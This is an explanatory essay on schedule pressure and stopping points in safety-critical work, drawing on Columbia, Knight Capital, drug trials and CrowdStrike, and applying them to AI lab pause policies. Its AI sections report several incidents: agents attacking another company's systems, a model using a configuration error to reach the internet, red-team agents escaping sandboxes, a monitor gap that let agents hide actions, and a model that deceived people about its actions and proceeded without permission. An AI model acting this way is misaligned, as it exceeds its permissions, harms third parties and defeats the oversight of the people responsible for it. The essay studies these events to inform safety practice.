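The loss of the shuttle Columbia is one of the better-documented cases of a schedule affecting safety. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station, Node 2, on 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle Atlantis hit one of its boosters. Managers asked for an analysis but let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

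On 16 January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, and people at NASA tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts. Almost all of the delay in correcting the mistake came from NASA's failure to decide anything about the strike, rather than from the time it took to notice it.

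The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions before the launch, but wrote only that it might well have had a subtle influence on how managers handled the two foam strikes. The manager who chaired the mission's decision-making team was also responsible for preparing a later flight, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. But schedule pressure can't be the whole explanation, because shuttles had been shedding foam since the first flight in 1981, long before anyone set the Node 2 date.

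### Software teams that are both fast and reliable

In software, however, teams that release changes more often can also have a lower failure rate. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google, asks software teams how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often releases fail and how quickly the team recovers. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on more than 23,000 responses from four years of surveys. In 2017 the best-performing teams released changes 46 times as often as the worst, and their changes were a fifth as likely to fail.

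The usual explanation is that frequent releases are small. A programmer can understand a small change, test it properly and reverse it without undoing much other work. If something breaks an hour after the release, the team knows where to look. A team that releases six months of work at once has to search through all of it, often while customers wait.

These surveys rely on what teams report about themselves, and good engineers may simply be both faster and more careful. Teams can release often and still be reliable, but releasing often doesn't guarantee reliability. In DORA's 2024 survey, the fastest group had the fewest failures, at about 5% of changes, but the second-fastest group had failures in about 20%, twice the rate of the next slower group.

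AI coding tools make it harder to correct mistakes. In 2024 DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of releases and a 1.5% fall in how much teams delivered. It suspected that stability fell because AI made it easy to write bigger changes. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that 90% of its nearly 5,000 respondents used AI at work, and that AI use was now associated with faster delivery but still with less stability. DORA concluded that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. Faster but less stable delivery is what one would expect if teams speed up writing code more than checking it.

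The software results are compatible with the Columbia investigation. A team that releases small changes gets quick feedback and can go back to yesterday's version, but NASA could not undo a shuttle launch. Schedule pressure at NASA also made people put off an analysis, whereas the best software teams run automated tests on every change. Frontier labs do both kinds of work. They can adjust a chatbot's filters much as they would other software, but training a new model takes months and can change many of its abilities at once.

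### Safety tests cut from months to days

In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* in the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the process, who said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, compared with several months previously. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

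OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is plausible for dangers testers already know how to look for, but automation helps less with the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months to find. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the article did not establish that OpenAI had missed anything dangerous because of its faster testing.

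### How fast is Anthropic moving?

Outsiders rarely get to measure a lab's speed from the inside. METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, based on interviews and internal data it examined between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the finding uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline and covers only well-defined tasks. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed.

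Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, mostly to assist human researchers.

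Much of this was invisible from outside. Anthropic had earlier published an estimated speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Three of those models, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that even well-informed people had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

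Anthropic's warning system may also have lagged. The company has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat.

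The estimate is uncertain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort. Tech Trenches reports that some released models seemed to get worse at its author's everyday programming while benchmark scores rose. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR found no convincing sign that an obstacle would slow progress in the next 12 months, though its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

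According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the group had found most informative. METR takes no payment from the labs, which makes its judgement easier to trust, but it depends on them for access.

If the estimate is roughly right, anyone who takes as long to respond to Anthropic's models as they did a year ago, such as a regulator or a safety team, will now fall about twice as far behind. The growth formula can't give an exact figure because the benchmark index doesn't count doublings of capability.

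### Amodei's plan to slow down

While METR was still at work, Amodei (2026) called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described building AI too fast as "reckless" and cited the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps even more. He also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal forecast, and other experts might put the danger much lower or higher.

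Amodei also said that he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant extent, so researchers could have learned little from them about how to prevent such behaviour. He compared studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument implies that the value of a delay depends on the safety work people do during it.

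In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law and announced some steps Anthropic would take without one. He still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

One step was to delay the next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January. The delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

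Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is exempt. The aim is to stop each new model from immediately speeding up the development of the next. Amodei called the policy an experiment and said the company might lengthen the wait. He suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

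Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training roughly one to two months apart. If models keep arriving at that rate, a 14-day wait would keep researchers on the previous model for up to two weeks longer. A wait of 60 to 90 days could be longer than the gap between models, in which case researchers would always be using one at least a generation old.

Critics consider even the longer wait too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. A 14-day wait per generation would then add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half, close to the time Amodei said he wanted. The real gain would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older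 models while they waited.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a related objection from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further by permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules.

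### Can anyone check the wait?

The 14-day rule is even harder for outsiders to verify than the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work, and some work is hard to classify. For example, using a model to find errors in training software could make the next model both safer and more capable.

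The critic accepts that some delay to training probably happened, because a false statement about it in Anthropic's prospectus could bring legal trouble. An outside body could check future delays if Anthropic gave it the planned dates in advance and let it see the records of how staff used each new model. Independent evaluators inside the company might do this, though thezvi reports that labs have so far given them less access than employees have. METR's review suggests that such a check is feasible, but that the public might see only the conclusion.

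### Will rivals wait too?

Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimated that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. If a rival is three months behind and keeps its pace, a six-week delay gives up half the lead. A company that expects this will be reluctant to wait long, which may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and recommended a much longer period for everyone.

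Anthropic has at least gone first. Its June pledge to slow down had applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, The Indian Express reported, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. OpenAI has paused some of its own training after incidents. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other labs to make the same commitment, but it set no threshold or date.

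A law could make American labs wait together, but Anthropic's lobbying has made some people doubt that the company wants a strong one. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions. In October, the company had promoted a draft bill that would have let the government halt a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk and would have overridden some state laws. Amodei now says states should be free to adopt stronger rules than the federal ones.

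An American law would not bind Chinese labs. In the worst case, each wait of 60 to 90 days would set American labs back by its full length, and a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone after two to six models. The actual setback should be smaller, since research would continue during the wait, and Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. How much delay the United States can accept therefore depends on estimates of Chinese progress, which are probably even harder to check than Anthropic's.

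## What makes a stopping point usable?

A waiting period gives people time to find a fault in a new model, but it does little good without a stopping point at which someone can keep the model from going ahead. An organisation can have a stopping point on paper and still fail to use it, either because the technology can't be stopped quickly or because nobody is sure who may order a stop.

### The switch and the authority to use it

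Engineers have several technical ways of stopping. In a rollback, they put the previous version of a program back into service. A shut-off cuts a system's power, network connection or access to tools. An automatic halt needs no human decision at the time. American stock exchanges, for example, normally suspend trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

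People who are able to stop a project may still hesitate to do so. An organisation can reduce this hesitation by setting a threshold for stopping beforehand, so that nobody has to argue about what counts as serious while the damage grows. It can also name a person who may stop the work without asking permission, and make sure that person does not suffer for a false alarm.

Workers in Toyota's car factories have long been able to pull a cord when they notice a defect, which calls a team leader over to look. If the leader hasn't cleared the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. The worker doesn't have to prove that the defect is serious. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the default was to fly unless the engineers could prove the danger.

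### Actions that nobody can take back

A stop has to come before any irreversible step. For an AI company, the clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. While the company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can withdraw the model or add filters. After it publishes them, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and retrain it to remove the safeguards.

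In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open model indefinitely for more safety tests. He said nobody can recall weights once they are out, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr. OpenAI published the weights the following month, after which it could no longer withdraw the model.

Theft of the weights has the same effect, even though no one decided on it. Other actions are irreversible because of their effects on outsiders. A company can shut down an AI agent that has broken into someone else's computers, but that doesn't bring back stolen data.

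### What the option to stop is worth

Economists worked out in 1974 why an irreversible step needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. People who leave it alone this year can still develop it next year, when they may know more about its value, but people who develop it now can't change their minds. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth something, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, similarly showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

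This argument favours waiting only if useful information arrives in the meantime. Developers often learn about a technology only by using it. In those cases, a small trial may be better than waiting or a full launch.

Suppose a firm's full launch gains 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 300 with probability 0.2, for an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. The firm could first spend 5 on a trial at 5% of full scale. The trial never gives a bad result for a good project, and it detects a bad one 90% of the time, at a loss of 15. The firm acts on a bad result with probability h.

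| What happens | Probability | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The project is good and the firm launches it | 0.80 | +100 |
| The project is bad and the trial misses it | 0.02 | −300 |
| The trial reveals a bad project and the firm stops | 0.18 × h | −15 |
| The trial reveals a bad project and the firm launches anyway | 0.18 × (1 − h) | −300 |

These add up to 20 + 51.3h, or 15 + 51.3h after subtracting the cost of the trial. A firm that always heeds a bad result (h = 1) can expect 66.3, more than three times the value of launching at once. A firm that never does (h = 0) can expect only 15, which is less than the 20 it could expect without a trial, because it pays for the trial but doesn't use the result.

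The trial is worth its cost if h is above about 0.1, so even a stubborn firm should usually run it. But each drop of ten percentage points in h reduces the trial's value by about 5, which is as much as the trial costs.

A firm that can lose only 50 before it goes bankrupt has much less reason to want a stopping point. It can expect 70 from launching at once and 71.3 from running a trial first and always heeding the result, so the stopping point is worth only 1.3 to the firm, compared with 46.3 to society.

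### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. On 1 August 2012 its software made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, investigated and concluded that the trouble started with code Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

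Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, with a counter that ended each order once enough shares had changed hands. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for SMARS that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. Over several days, staff installed the code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

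When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders that customers no longer needed. It turned 212 original orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent a group of them 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

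At 9:30, senior staff at Knight saw a very large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. But the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its monitoring screen didn't show limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

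Nobody had instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers started running Power Peg too. A rollback is normally a sensible response to a faulty release, but here the older version contained the fault.

Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when their losses passed a limit. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. It fixed the system responsible but didn't ask whether its other systems needed better protection.

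The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the main findings. The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, and many firms presumably have automatic e-mails that nobody reads. But Knight's staff could have stopped the fault without understanding it if they had had a rule to disconnect at a certain loss and diagnose the problem afterwards.

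### Boards that can halt a medical trial

Many large medical trials have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The committee can see how patients on the treatment are doing compared with the control group, while the sponsor and the doctors running the trial usually can't. The committee recommends a halt and the sponsor orders it, but a sponsor that ignored the recommendation would have to justify its decision to regulators.

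The committee and the sponsor normally agree before the trial on when to examine the data and what result would justify stopping, because every look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. If a treatment does nothing, testing it once at the usual 5% level carries a 5% chance of a false positive. Testing it at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first positive result raises that chance to about 14%.

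A common solution, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, is to require much stronger evidence early in the trial. If the committee reviews the data five times, it stops at the first review only if chance would produce such a result about five times in a million. By the last review, the threshold is four times in a hundred. Committees often accept weaker evidence when stopping for harm, because patients are at risk while the committee waits.

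The Women's Health Initiative used preset limits in a trial of hormone therapy with more than 16,000 American women. Its organisers had planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, breast cancer cases crossed the limit for harm, and an overall measure also suggested that the risks exceeded the benefits. The committee recommended stopping, and the investigators told the women to stop taking the pills. Many doctors had been prescribing this treatment because they believed it protected the heart.

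A committee like this probably has an h close to 1, because its members lose nothing if the treatment fails. AI companies can't copy the arrangement exactly. A medical committee can compare deaths or cancers against a control group, but AI companies have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. They could still let outsiders see the evidence and judge whether it crosses a threshold set in advance.

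### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, set thresholds of this kind, describing levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

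The pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe an escape clause in a footnote. At first, the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

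- Anthropic is clearly ahead: it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models have strong safety measures: it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, which is probably when a stop would matter most. As before, the chief executive and the safety officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have to approve it.

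Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so the old pledge was never really tested, and nobody can say which work would have continued during a pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have led to expensive safeguards or a pause. Any preset threshold has this serious problem if the people who measure the danger also bear the losses from stopping. Medical trials largely avoid it by having someone else do the measuring.

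Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will get less attention. Still, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

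The policy partly addresses the fear of raising an alarm. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. But this channel covers only breaches of the policy, and the policy now seldom requires a stop.

In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that's appropriate. It has since used that freedom to delay its next model's training. This discretion lets Anthropic stop before any rule requires it to, but outsiders can't predict when it will stop.

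### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its most advanced training twice. Two events led to the August pause: a July incident in which its agents attacked another company's systems, and tests on Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

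*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at that level. This preset threshold therefore seems to have contributed to the pause, although the incident alone might have been enough to cause it.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI did not name the person or committee that made the decision.

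Work could resume only once new safety and security requirements were in place, including stronger isolation of test environments and wider monitoring. OpenAI wrote these requirements after it had stopped, and it judged for itself whether it had met them. It restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

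OpenAI also introduced a standing rule for training and evaluation. Automated systems monitor a model's activity, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Like Toyota's cord, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause, and Knight's whole failure took 45 minutes. For released versions of Astra, OpenAI says the monitoring can stop suspicious activity automatically.

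The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

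Both pauses have ended. The second began only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the August requirements had evidently left some gaps. Outsiders have not confirmed that the later repairs were enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

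OpenAI now wants a more formal process before it trains a model. In its proposal, as thezvi describes it, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve it, and staff would record their dissents. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop isn't concentrated at one level of management.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

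In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. This decision was separate from the training pause, which concerned a different model.

Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI announced the decision as a company, and it isn't clear from Jain's account who had the final say.

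The company set no condition for releasing this version later. It hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and turn it into future GPT-6 models, so it didn't have to discard all its work. GPT-6 Astra remained available in the meantime.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is a real example of test results stopping a product, but it didn't require much restraint. According to thezvi, Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misleads its customers is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Holding back a model that customers badly wanted and that was dangerous mainly to other people would be better evidence of restraint.

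### Sunk costs and rivals

Money that an organisation has already spent is gone whether or not the project continues. If a half-built factory will cost another 100 to finish and will then be worth only 80, the owners should abandon it, however much they have spent. People find this difficult. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave some buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to more plays than those who had paid less, although everyone held the same tickets.

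Contracts can make it expensive to stop a project. The 1962 treaty in which Britain and France agreed to build the supersonic airliner Concorde had no provision for either country to withdraw. When a new British government wanted to cancel two years later, its lawyers warned that France could claim heavy damages, and the project continued.

Anthropic's computing contracts are a less clear case. Anthropic has to pay for most of the computers whether or not it trains a new model, so the payments themselves aren't a reason to continue, but it still needs revenue to make them.

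Rivals give companies another reason not to stop. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause at the time. One careless company could therefore have weakened both companies' stopping rules.

A pause at one lab doesn't oblige the others to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. But a stop can make it easier for a rival to wait. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had a lead, could hold back its own next large models. He didn't ask for a public commitment, because an agreement between competitors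 might raise legal problems.

### The case against stopping too readily

False alarms can make a stopping point do more harm than good. Suppose the trial in the earlier example rejected a good project with probability f, and the firm then abandoned the project for good. A firm that always followed the trial's result would have an expected payoff of 66.3 − 80f. This is better than launching at once unless the trial rejects more than 58% of good projects.

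If 98% of projects are good, however, launching at once is worth 92, and a trial whose result the firm always follows is worth about 92.1 − 98f, where f is the fraction of good projects that fail the trial. If even one good project in 500 fails, launching at once is better than running the trial.

Pausing a project usually costs much less than abandoning it. If a pause costs 1% of the loss it would prevent when an alarm is real, it is worthwhile as long as more than 1% of alarms are real. Organisations should therefore pause on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before they cancel. Disconnecting SMARS for an hour would have cost Knight little compared with what it lost.

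Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop responding to alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care and found that almost 89% were false. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If this happens often, users will have good reason to want weaker safeguards.

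A badly designed stop can cause the trouble it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced automatic trading halts, triggered when share prices had fallen by 5% and again when the fall reached 7%. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the scheme. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling.

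Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. Germany closed several nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident and replaced much of their output with coal power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Supporters of the closures mainly feared a rare disaster, whose probability is much harder to estimate than deaths from coal.

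## What can a small staged test show, and what does it miss?

People who can stop a project still need evidence to decide when to stop it. Staged testing can provide that evidence while the technology can harm only a few people. Developers first try the technology on a small group or in a few places, and expand only when the results meet conditions they set beforehand. Each of these small real-world trials is called a pilot. Pilots are good at revealing common faults that appear quickly and are easy to recognise, but many serious faults are rare, slow to appear and hard to recognise.

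### How a new drug reaches more people

Medicine has the most formal version. Before a company gives a new drug to anyone in the United States, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to review them, and it can put the trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The trials then go through the phases set out in the FDA's *Step 3*:

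| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work in patients, and what are its side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it really benefit patients, and does it have rarer or slower side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |
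| 4 | What else appears after approval? | Several thousand | Not fixed | Not applicable |

Researchers use each phase to design the next. In Phase 1, they find a tolerable dose to use in Phase 2. Phase 2 is too small to prove that the drug works, but it helps them plan Phase 3. The company needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug.

By the FDA's figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3, though other estimates are closer to 10. Drug companies therefore start human trials knowing the drug will probably fail. Developers in other fields usually expect their pilots to succeed, which makes a bad result easier to explain away.

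### Six men in one morning

A small trial can still expose everyone in it before the first result arrives. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system's T cells. The German company TeGenero hoped to use it to treat autoimmune diseases and a type of blood cancer. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six of the men got the drug, at 1/500 of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys, and two got a placebo.

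*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were ten minutes apart. Five of the six men who got the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first volunteer was already unwell when staff infused the last one. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

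Before the trial, an expert wrote to the ethics committee on TeGenero's headed paper that the risk of such an immune reaction was low but that nobody could completely exclude it. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that the regulator's medical assessor had not questioned the time between infusions. The ethics committee had also not asked why eight men would be dosed within two hours. Blood tests could not have helped, because an outside laboratory analysed the samples taken eight hours after infusion.

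If staff had waited a day after giving the first man the drug, they would almost certainly have spared the other five. Within months, an expert group appointed by the British government recommended that similar trials give one person the first dose and allow enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else gets one, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*.

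The European Medicines Agency now expects this in most early trials. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, researchers normally give the drug to one person in each new group, watch for reactions and review the data before they dose the rest. In healthy volunteers, they must stop if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe ones. They can extend the planned review time between doses, but they need approval for a change to the trial to shorten it.

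Dosing one person first helps most when nearly everyone would react. If all six people in a group would react, it cuts the number harmed from six to one. If each person instead has a one in three chance of reacting, dosing all six together would harm two on average. Dosing one first, and then the other five together if the first stays well, would still harm about 1.4 on average, because two times in three the first person has no reaction and the other five are dosed.

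Somebody also has to check on the first person before the test continues. In January 2016, a volunteer in a drug trial in Rennes, France, went to hospital on the evening of his fifth daily dose. The next morning, staff gave the other five men in his group another dose. The first man died, and several of the others suffered neurological harm. The following year, the European Medicines Agency revised its trial guideline to cover repeated doses as well as single ones.

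### The update that skipped the stages

Software companies can test in stages more easily because they can usually reverse a release. They first send a new version to a small "canary" group. If the program crashes or slows down there, they restore the old version. Otherwise, they release the new one to progressively larger groups, often called rings.

Before the outage of July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released only some of its updates in stages. New code for its Falcon program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent files describing new patterns of attack for Falcon to look for. It treated these as configuration data, which it could send quickly to all customers without the same stages.

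In February 2024 the company added a type of pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), several layers of testing missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the last field, as did the first few patterns that customers received. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value.

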